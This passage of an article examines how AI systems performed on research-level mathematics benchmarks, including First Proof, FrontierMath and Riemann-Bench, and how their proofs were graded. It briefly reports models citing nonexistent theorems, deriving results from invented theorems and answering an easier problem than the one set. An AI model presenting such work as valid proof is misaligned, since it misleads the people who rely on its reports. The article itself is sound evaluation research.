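| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Hairer, stochastic analysis | Not solved | Not claimed | No answer |
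| 2 | Nelson, representation theory | Not solved | Withdrawn | Correct |
| 3 | Williams, algebraic combinatorics | Not solved | Not claimed | No answer |
| 4 | Srivastava, polynomials with real roots | Not solved | Probably correct | No answer |
| 5 | Blumberg, algebraic topology | Right theorem, flawed proof | Probably correct | Correct |
| 6 | Spielman, networks | Not solved | Probably correct | No answer |
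| 7 | Weinberger, lattices in Lie groups | Not solved | Not claimed | Correct |
| 8 | Abouzaid, symplectic geometry | Flawed but repairable | Not claimed | Correct according to 5 of 7 experts |
| 9 | Kileel, tensors | Correct | Probably correct | Correct |
| 10 | Kolda, numerical linear algebra | Correct | Probably correct | Correct |

The three problems that both companies solved, 5, 9 and 10, all have a close precedent. Blumberg's own proof of Problem 5, for example, follows the outline of an earlier paper. This fits the idea that the systems were most reliable at adapting known proofs. But Problem 3 also had a related result, and neither company claimed to have solved it.

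**OpenAI** used an internal model that was still in training. *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) reports that the model solved Problems 9 and 10 first, then Problem 6, and Problem 4 two days later. The five proofs therefore came from different versions of the model. Staff sometimes suggested that the model retry a strategy that had looked promising. After experts commented on some of the proofs, staff asked for clearer versions. They also passed drafts between the model and ChatGPT for checking, and sometimes picked the best of several attempts. OpenAI conceded that the process was less clean than a properly controlled evaluation.

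**Google DeepMind** ran two versions of Aletheia, a harness built around Gemini, each with a different underlying model. Feng, Jung and colleagues (2026) state in *Aletheia tackles FirstProof autonomously* that they pasted in the problems unchanged and that nobody intervened until the answers were final. They could not get permission to publish before the deadline, so they e-mailed the answers to the First Proof team 52 minutes before the official solutions came out. Abouzaid later confirmed that the answers had existed by then.

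Aletheia gave no answer to four of the problems, whereas OpenAI posted an attempt at all ten. Feng and colleagues designed Aletheia to hold back doubtful answers because they believe many mathematicians would accept fewer solutions in return for fewer wrong ones. In a final check, Gemini 3 Deep Think also rejected an attempt at Problem 3 by one version of Aletheia, but it passed a seriously flawed proof of Problem 7 after making some repairs.

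### Verdicts that changed

OpenAI initially thought six of its proofs were probably correct, but changed its mind about Problem 2 after reading the official comments and other mathematicians' analysis. Howlett (2026) reports in *First Proof is AI’s toughest math test yet. The results are mixed* that experts were questioning many other seemingly credible submissions almost as soon as the team released its solutions.

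Google DeepMind revised its verdicts both up and down. Three experts had quickly approved one version's answer to Problem 8 but found gaps on a closer reading, and Feng and colleagues downgraded it to inadequate. The team had marked a correct answer to Problem 10 as wrong because of a misunderstanding between one expert and the lead author. The team had also guessed that the second version's proof of Problem 7 was wrong, partly because it arrived late and they had little expertise in the subject. Three experts later agreed that it was correct.

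The first version's proof of Problem 7 was wrong. The subtle mistake involves the Euler characteristic, which for a finite shape made of points, edges and faces is the number of points minus edges plus faces. If a symmetry swaps the pieces in pairs and leaves none in place, each of these numbers is even, so the Euler characteristic is even. The proof used this rule for shapes that may have infinitely many pieces, where the counting argument no longer works. Weinberger gives an example of an infinite shape that has such a symmetry but an Euler characteristic of 1.

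Months later, this error was still hard for a program to find. *Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification* (2026) tested an automatic checker on both of Aletheia's proofs of Problem 7. Before giving it the flawed proof, the researchers removed a second argument that depended on the first and stated an assumption that specialists take for granted. Otherwise, the checker might have objected to the unstated assumption and overlooked the real mistake.

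The experts disagreed about whether the answer to Problem 8 was "correct", which Feng and colleagues had defined as publishable after minor revisions. None of the seven mathematicians who read the second version's answer found an error, but most found parts of it vague, especially where the smoothed corners have to join up along the edges. Five thought this could be fixed in revision, while two considered the proof incomplete. The argument for joining the corners had also gone wrong in the First Proof team's own tests.

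### Why there is no official score

The team had asked for solutions without any human mathematical input and, ideally, complete transcripts. But entrants ran their own systems, and nobody checked how. Several public entries seemed to have come from week-long conversations with mathematicians. OpenAI's suggestions about strategy are also hard to reconcile with the rules. In Howlett's article, Williams asks how anyone could judge how much of such a solution is the human's work and how much is the AI's.

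Even Google DeepMind's strict procedure allowed some human help. One version of Aletheia solved four problems and the other four or five, depending on Problem 8. The total of six comes from taking the better answer to each problem, as chosen by human experts. Feng and colleagues believed the rules allowed this, but they acknowledge that selecting from several attempts can give a huge advantage that has little to do with a system's ability.

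The uncertain amount of human help also makes it hard to explain why the companies did so much better than the public. The companies may have had stronger models or better harnesses, and Scientific American mentions undisclosed help from mathematicians as another possibility.

The organizers had not arranged formal grading either. Anyone could comment on the solutions in an online forum, and a proof counted as correct if the discussion reached a rough consensus. The amount of material made checking harder. The mathematician Daniel Litt, who was not on the team, told Scientific American that the models had also produced "thousands and thousands of pages of garbage".

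The total therefore depends on which solutions one accepts. The experts in Google DeepMind's final assessment unanimously approved five of Aletheia's solutions, which count if one trusts the company's account of how it ran the system. Adding the disputed answer to Problem 8 makes six, and adding OpenAI's proofs of Problems 4 and 6 makes eight. Scientific American reported that up to eight problems were at least partially solved, while Moskowitz, in *First Proof’s second batch of math problems test AI*, gives at least six. Litt had expected two or three clearly correct solutions from public models, which is about what they produced, but the overall performance was better than he had expected.

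## Writing questions that models fail, May 2025 to June 2026

Other groups of mathematicians avoided the grading problems of First Proof's first batch by writing questions with a single known answer. They tried to write questions that current models would fail, and within a year such questions had become very difficult to write.

### The Berkeley meeting

Epoch AI wanted 50 research-level problems for the fourth tier of FrontierMath. Many mathematicians ignored its first requests because they did not find the requests credible or did not care about the money. So Epoch invited about thirty people to Berkeley for the weekend of 17 and 18 May 2025 (Epoch AI, *2025 FrontierMath Symposium*).

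Under the rules in *Mathematicians interact with AI, July 2025 update* (Asok, 2025), a program had to be able to check each answer and nobody should be able to guess it, as on the lower tiers. If finding the answer took a lot of computation, the question's author had to supply scripts that ran in under an hour on standard hardware.

The participants worked in groups by field and tested their draft problems on o4-mini, which OpenAI had released a month earlier. According to Scientific American's *At Secret Math Meeting, Researchers Struggle to Outsmart AI*, a problem's author earned $7,500 if o4-mini could not solve it. Epoch AI also planned an award for the best problem, based partly on how long the judges expected AI to be unable to solve it.

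The problem writers signed a non-disclosure agreement and communicated only through Signal, an encrypted messaging app, because a language model might scan ordinary e-mail and learn the problems. This helped keep the problems off the web, but OpenAI still had access to more than half of them.

Ken Ono, a number theorist who was one of the judges and a consultant for Epoch, gave o4-mini what he called an open, PhD-level question. The model spent two minutes on the literature, then tried a simplified version of the question, and gave a correct solution after about ten minutes. By the end of the weekend, the group had found ten questions it could not solve.

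### The argument over the press coverage

Scientific American called the meeting secret and reported that the model did in minutes work that would take an expert weeks or months. Ono told the magazine that such models were already outperforming most of the best graduate students in some ways.

Asok wrote his reply with input from five other mathematicians, including another judge. He points out that Epoch had advertised the meeting on social media and that the agreement covered only the problems. Most participants also didn't think they were writing research problems, since in research nobody tells you in advance that a question has an answer or that a computer can find it.

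In his account, the models were good at finding papers and applied standard methods well in combinatorics. But they could not solve problems that needed several steps and some ingenuity, even when participants supplied the first steps. Topologists found that the models could not draw a simple knot diagram and manipulate it. The models got some correct answers by solving a much easier problem that happened to have the same answer, which Asok would fail a student for doing.

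Scientific American printed neither Ono's question nor the solution, so readers can't tell how good the reasoning was. Ono sounded more cautious in Physics Today's *Q&A*, where he recalled that o4-mini might get a research-level problem wrong but "knew the right papers". In *FrontierMath benchmark shows AI struggling with advanced mathematics*, Wolf (2025) reports that the model scored 6.3% on the finished tier, which is 3 of the 48 private problems. That score doesn't settle the argument either, because Epoch had paid the problem writers to find problems that o4-mini failed.

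### Riemann-Bench

Surge AI, a company that sells data and training environments to AI developers, made a smaller set with a stricter check on the answers. *Riemann-Bench* (Garre, Knutsen and colleagues, 2026) describes 25 private problems that mathematicians had met in their own research and had often spent weeks solving. Surge accepted a problem only after two other experts had solved it without seeing the author's solution.

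One problem is about Hahn series, which are infinite series whose exponents can be any real numbers. The task is to count the algebraic structures of a certain kind that satisfy three conditions. The solution shows that every such structure consists of pieces from a short list, uses the conditions to rule out most combinations, and counts the rest. An expert estimated the work at 40 to 50 hours. One model replaced the set-up with an irrelevant theory of "generalized scales", cited a theorem that does not exist, and answered 2²⁹⁹, which is far too large.

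Garre and colleagues ran seven models 100 times on each problem. The best two, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 6%. The researchers conclude that research-level mathematics remains beyond current models.

That conclusion did not survive a change in Surge's own set-up. The paper says that it put no artificial limit on the models' token budgets, but Surge AI later disclosed that the first runs had stopped after an hour. It removed the time limit and tested the models again when their performance was more stable. The new scores for six of the seven models appear on the leaderboard in Surge AI's *Riemann-bench*:

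| Model | Paper | Leaderboard |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.2 | 2% | 37.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6% | 33.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 6% | 27.2% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 4% | 12% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2% | 11.2% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 3% | 8% |

GPT-5.2 went from joint last to first. The leaderboard uses GPT-5.2's extra-high reasoning setting, and the paper doesn't specify its setting, so the time limit may not explain the whole change. Either way, the original scores mostly measured how Surge ran the models. Newer models have done much better, and GPT-5.6 Sol leads with 74.4%.

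### Benchmarks in Leipzig

Between April and mid-May 2026, 49 mathematicians wrote 100 questions, most of them at a three-day workshop at the Max Planck Institute in Leipzig. First Proof had used unpublished results, but the Leipzig organisers required questions to be based on published work, so that a model would not fail just because it had never seen the source material. Many contributors would have preferred to use their current research.

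One question is how many orderings of the numbers 1 to 20 have exactly 30 pairs in the wrong order and avoid two patterns, 1324 and 2314. An ordering avoids 1324 if no four of its entries, read from left to right, run smallest, third smallest, second smallest, largest.

A question could enter the collection only if at most three of five current models answered it correctly. For 41 of the final 100 questions, none of the five models answered correctly in its single attempt. GPT-5.5 solved 44 questions, Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 15, Claude Opus 4.7 solved 13, DeepSeek-V4-Pro solved 10 and Grok 4.3 solved 6.

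These scores are not a fair ranking. Zibrowius and co-authors ran GPT-5.5 at its highest effort setting, but ran Gemini one level below its maximum and Claude two levels below because both timed out too often at full effort. They also reduced DeepSeek's effort. None of the models could search the web or run code.

Twenty runs by each of three models then left 16 questions unsolved. GPT-5.5 Pro and Gemini 3.1 Pro Deep Think, which reason for longer, next tried every question three times, leaving only two unsolved. GPT-5.5 Pro solved 88 questions and Deep Think 56, but the conditions were again unequal. The organisers reran GPT-5.5 Pro when it gave no answer, but did not rerun Deep Think on the 14 to 19 questions it left blank in each run.

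In September, newer models had one attempt each. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol Pro both solved 91 questions, and only one question remained that no model had solved. These models could all search the web, and all but one could run code. Running code matters a lot, since GPT-5.6 Sol solved 90 questions with it at maximum effort and 68 without it at a slightly lower effort setting. The questions had also been public since June, so some of the improvement may come from contamination.

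### "Unsolved" after how many tries?

If a model has probability p of solving a question on any one try, it fails all of k independent tries with probability (1 − p)ᵏ. For p = 5%, the question has a 95% chance of being "unsolved" after one try, about 36% after twenty and about 5% after sixty.

Twenty failures in a row are also weak evidence that a model can't solve a question. A model with a 14% chance of solving it on each try will fail all twenty tries about 5% of the time.

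The formula gives badly wrong results if p is an average over many questions, as with o3-mini's eight tries on FrontierMath. Claude Opus 4.7 was right in 15% of its Leipzig runs. If it had had a 15% chance on each question, it would have solved about 96 of the 100 at least once in twenty tries. It solved 44, because its chance varied widely from question to question.

| Model, 20 runs per question | Runs that were correct | Answers that were correct | Questions solved at least once |
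| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.5 | 52% | 75% | 75 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 20% | 49% | 40 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 15% | 23% | 44 |

The middle column leaves out runs in which the model gave no answer. Gemini was right more often than Claude, but Claude solved more questions, so which model is better depends on how many tries each gets.

Putting an observed success rate into the formula also gives estimates that are slightly too low on average, because the curve flattens as p rises. Garre and colleagues avoid this by counting. If c of n recorded runs were correct, they calculate

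pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k runs from n. This is the share of all possible selections of k runs that include at least one correct run. With 5 correct runs out of 100 and k = 20, it gives 68%. But their results table gives only the scores for k = 1, where the formula reduces to c/n. An average of 6% on 25 problems could mean that a model solved one problem nearly every time and another about half the time, or that it occasionally solved all of them. The number of problems each model ever solved would have told these apart.

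Extra attempts help less and less. For *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* (2025), Epoch AI ran GPT-5 on the benchmark's first three tiers 32 times. The model solved 29% of the problems in one run and 46% at least once in 32 runs. Doubling the runs from one to two added 5.4 percentage points, but doubling them from 16 to 32 added only 1.5. Epoch then chose ten problems that GPT-5 had never solved and ran the model another 100 times on each. It solved none of them.

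This still doesn't prove that the ten were impossible for GPT-5. Epoch points out that a model with a 50% chance of getting each of ten steps right succeeds once in 1,024 tries on average. It would need about 709 tries for an even chance of at least one success. In Leipzig, weaker models with twenty tries each had already solved two of the four questions that every model failed in September.

### Picking the right answer

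A model with a 5% chance of being right on each try gives, on average, one right answer in twenty. In Leipzig, model judges found the right answer by comparing every answer with the author's. A mathematician working on an open question has no known answer to compare with, and a random pick from the twenty would be right 5% of the time, the same as asking once.

Taking the most common answer across runs works only if no wrong answer is more common. On 19 questions, Claude was correct in at most three of its twenty runs, so four runs with the same wrong answer would outvote the correct one.

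Some answers are easy to check once a model has found them. Anyone can confirm the factors of a large number by multiplying them, so twenty tries at factoring it are more useful than one. But checking the number of orderings in the Leipzig question requires counting them again.

### Keeping the questions that a model failed

Question writers test their drafts on models because they can't tell in advance which questions will be hard. In Epoch AI's *AI can now do math. But can it ask good questions?*, Ono calls this "very difficult to predict". But selecting questions because a model fails them makes that model look worse than it is.

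Suppose a model has a 50% chance of solving each of 100 draft questions, and the question writers keep the 50 or so that it fails. It scores zero on the kept questions, but if it is asked them again, it will solve about half. The Leipzig scores show a small change in this direction. Most of the first scores came from the same single attempts that decided whether a question could enter. When the organisers had three of the models retested, with twenty attempts per question, GPT-5.5's average rose from 44% to 52%, Gemini's from 15% to 20% and Claude's from 13% to 15%. Surge AI carried out the second set of runs, so different settings may also have contributed.

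Selection can also distort comparisons between models. The Leipzig rule excluded questions that four or five models could solve. If all five models solved 40 easy questions and only GPT-5.5 solved another 40 hard ones, GPT-5.5 would lead by 80 to 40 on the full set, but by 40 to 0 after the rule removed the easy questions. The rule probably made the weaker models look further behind than they were.

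Keeping only the questions that models fail also raises the share with wrong answer keys. If 10 of 100 drafts have a wrong key and a model solves 80% of the other 90, it fails 18 sound questions and all 10 faulty ones. More than a third of the 28 questions kept are faulty, and that share rises as models improve.

Late in the Leipzig evaluation, authors corrected four answers, changing three of them to the answer GPT-5.5 Pro had given. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* lists 12 corrections and 7 removals among the tier's 50 problems, an error rate of 38%. The rate for the first three tiers was 43%, so there is no sign that selecting problems that o4-mini failed made the fourth tier less reliable.

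Questions written to defeat one generation of models can also become easy for the next. GPT-5.4 Pro scored 38% on the fourth tier in early 2026. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reports that the model solved one problem apparently by finding a 2011 preprint, unknown to the problem's author, that let it skip much of the intended work. By September, GPT-6 Astra had solved 40 of the 41 private problems in the corrected version (97.6%), according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*.

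One way to avoid selecting against a model is to choose questions at random. *Beyond Selected Breakthroughs* (2026) tests models on a random sample of conjectures that mathematicians have stated in recent papers. This sample better represents what mathematicians want to know, but graders have no known answers to check the models' work against.

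## First Proof's second batch: refereed like a journal, June 2026

For First Proof's second batch, the organisers again collected results that mathematicians had proved but not published. Unlike in February, they ran every AI system themselves and had specialists referee every solution. On 10 June 2026, Abouzaid and colleagues published the verdicts, the human proofs, the AI solutions, the referees' reports and the systems' logs.

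### Choosing the problems

The organisers asked for problems that need a nonstandard insight and have a proof of at most eight pages, up from about five in February. Contributors agreed not to work or consult for AI companies from March to September 2026, and to keep their problems away from AI systems except in the organisers' own tests.

Each contributor also wrote a statement in advance about what was new in the proof, how it worked and how hard the problem was. This makes it harder to decide afterwards that any problem a model solved was easy. For Problem 8, Sam Payne and Jidong Wang split their proof into three steps. They gave a sufficiently advanced AI system a 60–70% chance of seeing that the answer is yes and constructing the required map, and a 40–50% chance of verifying that the map works. No system completed all three steps.

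In late April the contributors tried their problems on ChatGPT 5.4 and 5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7, with zero data retention. Gilbert, a contributor, recalls in *First Proof, Second Proof* that there were about 20 candidate problems. The organisers dropped two, one because a model had immediately reduced it to a published result, and the other because a model's search had found a paper from which it followed quickly.

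None of these models solved any of the final ten problems within the 30-minute limit. The selection effect seen in the Leipzig questions should be small here, because the screening removed only two candidate problems. The organisers did not try ChatGPT 5.5 Pro, which was not available with zero data retention. Three of the four systems in the main test used that model.

The screening was probably better at finding easy problems than at finding related papers. According to Gilbert, the versions with zero data retention made no web queries and invented references. One referee later pointed out that an expert who knew certain earlier work could solve Problem 1 in a few hours, though it took its authors several days.

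An expert also refereed each human proof before the test, and some contributors revised theirs in response. The organisers then chose ten problems with a balance of fields, places and apparent difficulty. They set aside a few others, including Gilbert's, for an informal public experiment that was to begin on 17 June.

### Four systems, run by the organisers

Entrants could use only models that were available to the public on 28 May 2026. This excluded Google's Aletheia and the full, unreleased version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos (Castelvecchi, 2026, *Humans outperform AI at this highly rigorous mathematics test*). OpenAI was the only big company to take part. Anthropic donated money but did not enter a model.

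OpenAI entered ChatGPT 5.5 Pro without an added harness. The organisers ran it at its highest reasoning setting, with the same prompt for every problem. The other three entries were harnesses from universities.

**ProofCouncil**, from the IMProofBench team, has one copy of GPT-5.5 Pro write a proof and another copy criticise it. The critic remembers earlier drafts, so the harness replaces it with a fresh copy every three rounds (Schmitt, Gehrunger and colleagues, 2026, *ProofCouncil*). A proof counts as finished only when a fresh critic accepts it. The writer can also consult a council of three models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, or ask another agent to run calculations.

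**The UCLA Moonshot Harness** also uses GPT-5.5 Pro. Nine members of the team behind the survey of formal mathematics cited earlier developed or led the harness. Jiang and colleagues disclose this conflict of interest.

**Momus**, from Princeton, uses Gemini 3.1 Pro.

The organisers started each harness on a fresh rented computer, fed it all ten problems and collected the output within 24 hours. Nobody could interact with a system during its run. Each solution could be at most 12 pages long. Spending was unlimited, but the systems had to log how many tokens they used, and the university teams had to let First Proof publish their code.

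### What the verdicts meant

The organisers replaced the systems' names with those of animals, such as Ocelot, Badger and Marmot, and the 30 referees, three for each problem, met at Harvard on 4 and 5 June. How many of the three read a solution depended on how intricate it looked. They chose between four verdicts:

- **Essentially flawless.** Any remaining disagreement is about style.
- **Minor revisions.** There are a few errors that are easy to correct.
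- **Major revisions.** The strategy may work, but fixing a flaw in how the solution carries it out would take significant work.
- **Reject.** It is not clear that anyone could rescue the strategy.

The first two verdicts count as a pass, so the line between minor and major revisions matters most. The organisers told referees who were unsure about a gap or error to imagine a mathematician with the relevant knowledge fixing it. If a referee was confident enough in the fix not to need to check it, the solution needed only minor revisions.

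For example, UCLA's solution to Problem 2 passed. One referee could not follow one of its steps, but the step turned out to be an immediate consequence of a formula in some linear algebra textbooks. ProofCouncil's solution to Problem 10 received a verdict of major revisions. It had the right approach, but one referee estimated that an expert would need between two days and a week to rewrite it.

Bad writing or citations could keep a correct, comprehensible solution from getting the top verdict, but could not lower its verdict below minor revisions, which still counted as a pass. The referees agreed that UCLA's solution to Problem 7 was not fit to publish, but it passed because its arguments were correct. Gilbert had described an earlier plan that required correct citations. That rule would have lowered the scores, because several solutions used earlier work without crediting it. A pass in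 the second batch therefore means that a proof is correct or easy to correct, which is a lower standard than a journal's.

### Results

An editorial board used the referees' reports to reach one verdict per solution. The table also shows how long the contributors worked on each problem, or how long they thought it would take someone else, if they stated a time.

| Problem and field | Human time | ProofCouncil | UCLA | ChatGPT 5.5 Pro | Momus |
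| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1, computability theory | Several days | Minor | Minor | Minor | Reject |
| 2, discrete geometry | Possibly years without a related proof | Minor | Minor | Minor | Reject |
| 3, discrete probability | – | Minor | Reject | Reject | Reject |
| 4, metric geometry | Two weeks, part-time | Reject | Reject | Reject | Reject |
| 5, stochastic equations | 4–5 weeks | Flawless | Reject | Reject | Reject |
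| 6, lattice theory | 4–5 months | No entry | Flawless | Flawless | Reject |
| 7, combinatorial topology | A few hours | Flawless | Minor | Flawless | Minor |
| 8, matroids | – | Reject | Major | Reject | Reject |
| 9, algebraic combinatorics | – | Minor | Minor | Minor | Reject |
| 10, von Neumann algebras | 2–3 weeks for a graduate student | Major | Reject | Major | Reject |

Of the 39 solutions, 5 were essentially flawless, 12 needed minor revisions, 3 needed major revisions and 19 were rejected. Six of ProofCouncil's nine solutions passed, as did five of ten each from UCLA's harness and ChatGPT 5.5 Pro, and one from Momus. Seven of the ten problems had a passing solution from at least one system.

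No system made substantial progress on Problem 4. ProofCouncil's entry contained some of the ideas in the human proof and made clear that it did not prove the main result. ChatGPT 5.5 Pro deduced the result from a theorem it had invented. Both got the lowest verdict, because the scale has no category for an honest partial solution.

The time humans spent on a problem was a poor predictor of how well the systems would do. Problem 6 took its authors, Joshua Greene and Duncan McCoy, the longest, but ChatGPT 5.5 Pro wrote an essentially flawless proof for $11. The problem concerns trees, which are networks without loops, whose points each have a whole-number weight. The product of a point with itself is its weight, the product of two neighbours is −1, and the product of any other two points is 0. These rules extend to sums and differences of points, and the problem assumes that the product of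 any nonzero combination with itself is positive. A point is irreducible if it is not the sum of two nonzero combinations whose product is zero or more. The task is to prove that if exactly one point has a weight smaller than its number of neighbours, then some point is irreducible.

Suppose the tree is a chain x–y–z with weights 2, 1 and 3. Only y has a weight smaller than its number of neighbours. If y = a + b with a·b ≥ 0, then y·y = a·a + b·b + 2a·b, which is at least 2 because a·a and b·b are positive whole numbers. But y·y is 1, so y is irreducible. The same argument works for any point of weight 1. The difficult case is a tree with no such point.

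ProofCouncil has no entry for Problem 6 because OpenAI's service returned repeated errors and the harness did not recover. Abouzaid and colleagues think ProofCouncil would plausibly have got the top verdict, since it did at least as well as ChatGPT 5.5 Pro on every other problem. This is probably why some accounts credit ProofCouncil with seven.

In *AI scores a 'C–' on its hardest math test yet*, Howlett (2026) credits it with six or seven problems, ChatGPT 5.5 Pro with four or five, and all the systems together with six or seven. He attributes these ranges to borderline verdicts. However, counting with and without Problem 6 gives the same three ranges, if ProofCouncil is given the benefit of the doubt.

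The headline of Castelvecchi's article, which says that humans outperformed AI, rests on a lopsided comparison. The organisers chose only problems that humans had already solved, so the human score was bound to be ten out of ten. Some of the authors had also worked for weeks or months, while the systems had a day.

### What the extra money bought

| System | Problems passed | Total cost | Cost per pass |
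| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ProofCouncil | 6 of 9 | $3,186 | $531 |
| UCLA | 5 of 10 | $4,799 | $960 |
| ChatGPT 5.5 Pro | 5 of 10 | $117 | $23 |
| Momus | 1 of 10 | About $1,014 | About $1,014 |

UCLA's harness cost 41 times as much as ChatGPT 5.5 Pro and received passing grades on the same five problems. It did slightly better on Problem 8 and slightly worse on Problems 7 and 10. The evidence that a harness improves on its base model therefore comes from ProofCouncil, which also received passing grades on Problems 3 and 5.

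That is a real gain, but it rests on one run of each system. The organisers could have run ChatGPT 5.5 Pro about 30 times on each of the nine problems for what ProofCouncil spent. One of those runs might also have solved Problem 3 or 5, although somebody would then have had to pick out the good proof. Part of ProofCouncil's cost goes to a critic that does some of this sorting.

ProofCouncil spent little on problems it could solve easily, for example $36 on Problem 9 and $44 on Problem 7. About 61% of its spending went on the three problems where its solutions failed, including $951 on Problem 4. Howlett reports that Abouzaid worries that grant proposals will one day need large budgets to buy tokens from technology companies.

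Momus's score is not a fair measure of either the harness or Gemini 3.1 Pro. Momus's developers found that the runs had been corrupted, with at least four calls showing signs of a timeout or of processes interfering with each other. In some cases the harness had inserted disclaimers into the solutions. The cost is an estimate based on Google's list prices, because Momus logged tokens but not charges.

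### How far the referees agreed

The mathematicians who set the problems suggested the referees, who might therefore have shared their ideas of how a proof should go. Richard Schwartz, who set Problem 2, was apparently also one of its referees, because one referee complained that a solution had failed to cite "mine", meaning Schwartz's paper.

There is little sign of a bias towards the authors' methods. Such a bias would most harm correct proofs that take a different route, but ProofCouncil's proof of Problem 5 differed from the human one, and all three referees called it essentially flawless. The three solutions that passed on Problem 9 also differed from the human proof and from each other.

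A later dataset shows how often the referees agreed. Barkallah, Bailey and colleagues (2026), in *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification*, built FirstProofGradingBench from the referees' reports to test automatic graders. They left out one system whose proofs each contained many errors, then kept only solutions that the referees unanimously found either seriously flawed or essentially flawless. This left 13 flawed proofs and 3 correct ones, with 24 separate errors.

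The system left out of the dataset is not named, but it was almost certainly Momus, which had nine rejections. The other three systems had 13 failing solutions between them. If Momus was left out, the referees must have agreed unanimously that all 13 should fail. The other 13 solutions missing from the dataset all passed, but were left out because at least one referee asked for revisions. A solution would be left out even if every referee wanted minor revisions, so the dataset's small size is not a sign of disagreement.

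The editors' summaries record disagreements between referees, but none over whether a solution passed. One referee thought ProofCouncil's solution to Problem 1 was essentially flawless, while the other wanted minor revisions. The referees of Problem 8 debated whether ProofCouncil's solution needed major revisions or deserved rejection. The solution relied on a claim that they thought was probably true. They spent a lot of time trying to prove it and had some ideas, but agreed that a proof would take substantial work.

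The referees agreed much more closely than the mathematicians in the IMProofBench regrading, who gave the same mark in only 56% of comparisons. But the referees were not fully independent. They met in person, could ask each other to clarify mathematical points, and sometimes compared the four solutions to a problem. They could also have missed the same error, since they had two days for a process that Howlett says usually takes at least half a year.

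The results suggest that a single grader who knows the field well can usually tell a pass from a fail. ChatGPT 5.5 Pro's proof for Problem 5 failed because it cited a result as holding everywhere when it holds only almost everywhere, meaning that it can fail on a set of probability zero. The editors thought that a non-expert would have trouble finding this mistake. A single grader's finer distinctions, such as between major revisions and rejection, are less reliable. Authors' judgments of how difficult their own problems are also tend to be less reliable, as the referee's comment on Problem 1 shows.

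### Models as referees

The referees' verdicts also provide a check on ProofCouncil's critic, which decided when a proof was finished. On Problem 10, a critic that remembered earlier drafts accepted the proof in seven rounds, but fresh critics rejected it every time. The referees agreed with the fresh critics. On Problem 8, a critic accepted the proof that the referees later rejected. On Problem 3, the critic rejected every draft, including one that the referees passed.

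Schmitt and colleagues then asked GPT-5.5 Pro to grade the failed solution to Problem 8. It flagged the right part of the proof as suspect but recommended only minor revisions. It changed this to major revisions after it was given the human proof. It did not agree with high confidence that the central claim lacked a proof until it was given the referees' reports. A model grader meant for open problems therefore needs to be tested without the reference solution.

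Model critics can also miss a misreading of the question. While preparing for First Proof, Schmitt and colleagues ran ProofCouncil on 30 open problems from researchers, 21 of whom sent reviews. Five said the solution was complete, but two said ProofCouncil had correctly solved an easier problem than the one they had set. The critic tends to interpret a question the same way as the model that wrote the proof, so it is unlikely to catch the mistake.

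Barkallah and colleagues, who include Abouzaid, try to make proofs easier to check by having a model rewrite them as small blocks. Each block gives its assumptions, conclusion and reasoning, and a model checks each one separately. In one olympiad proof, an early result was that a set could not contain both a number and its negative. A later step misused this result to mean that all the set's nonzero members had the same sign. The set {1, −2} satisfies the first statement but not the second, and the mismatch is much easier to see when the two statements are side by side.

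On FirstProofGradingBench, one run of this method with GPT-5.5 found 66% of the 24 errors the referees had identified, compared with 54% when the model read the whole proof at once, a difference of about three errors. About a quarter of each method's objections matched nothing in the referees' reports. Barkallah and colleagues count these as false alarms, although some could be real errors that the referees missed.

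These results are weak evidence of how often the method would reject a good proof, because the dataset contains only three correct ones. The dataset also leaves out every solution for which a referee wanted only minor revisions, so a grader that can't distinguish a harmless gap from a fatal one could do well on it and still be of little use in a real test.

Nie, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review*, measured that kind of mistake directly. They wanted a filter that rejects as many invalid proofs as possible but no more than 5% of the valid ones. One set of model calls looks for possible errors, and another decides whether each one is real and serious enough to invalidate the proof. On solutions to First Proof problems, the best version rejected 62% of the invalid ones. Having the same model judge each whole solution 16 times and counting the votes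 rejected only 36%. They used weak models to imitate problems that are too hard for the grader. The figures are somewhat optimistic because they chose the cut-off for rejection using the same solutions they tested the filter on.

A filter like this would reduce the work for human referees without replacing them. In the Google DeepMind project on open Erdős problems, only 13 of 200 solutions were correct. At the error rates Nie and colleagues measured, the filter would keep about 12 of the 13 correct solutions and 70 of the other 187. Mathematicians would then read about seven solutions for each correct one, instead of fifteen.

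Stronger models are already useful for finding errors. By October 2026, Nie and colleagues had used their method with frontier models to review 11 OpenAI preprints. It found mistakes in all of them, which experts confirmed, although the main results held after corrections. An expert can check a specific objection fairly quickly, but if the method finds nothing wrong, someone still has to read the whole proof.

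## Recall or reasoning: what the referees' reports show

The referees of the second batch also judged where each argument came from. They looked for new ideas, checked whether each solution credited the work it used, and often named the paper it resembled. Abouzaid and colleagues published these judgments alongside the authors' advance statements about what was new in the human proofs. Together, these are enough to tell, for several problems, whether a system recalled, adapted or derived its main idea.

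### Problem 2: a published proof carried over

A paper Möbius band is a strip of paper given a half twist and glued end to end. Schwartz proved in 2025 that a strip of width 1 has to be longer than √3, about 1.73, to form one. For Problem 2, he divided the strip into triangles that may change shape, as long as each triangle's edge on the strip's border gets shorter and its two edges across the strip get longer. The task is to prove that √3 is still the limit.

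The hard part of Schwartz's proof is to find two straight segments across the strip, A and B, that end up at right angles in one plane without crossing. The rest is school geometry. Suppose the strip has length β and the ends of A are a distance t apart along it, so A has length √(1 + t²). A Möbius band has a single border, of length 2β, which the ends of A divide into arcs of lengths β + t and β − t. Each arc contains one end of B. Since B is at least 1 long and points straight away from A, the arc through B's far end has to be at least √(5 + t²) long. The other arc also joins the ends of A, so it is at least √(1 + t²) long. If the far end is on the longer arc, then

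β ≥ √(5 + t²) − t and β ≥ √(1 + t²) + t.

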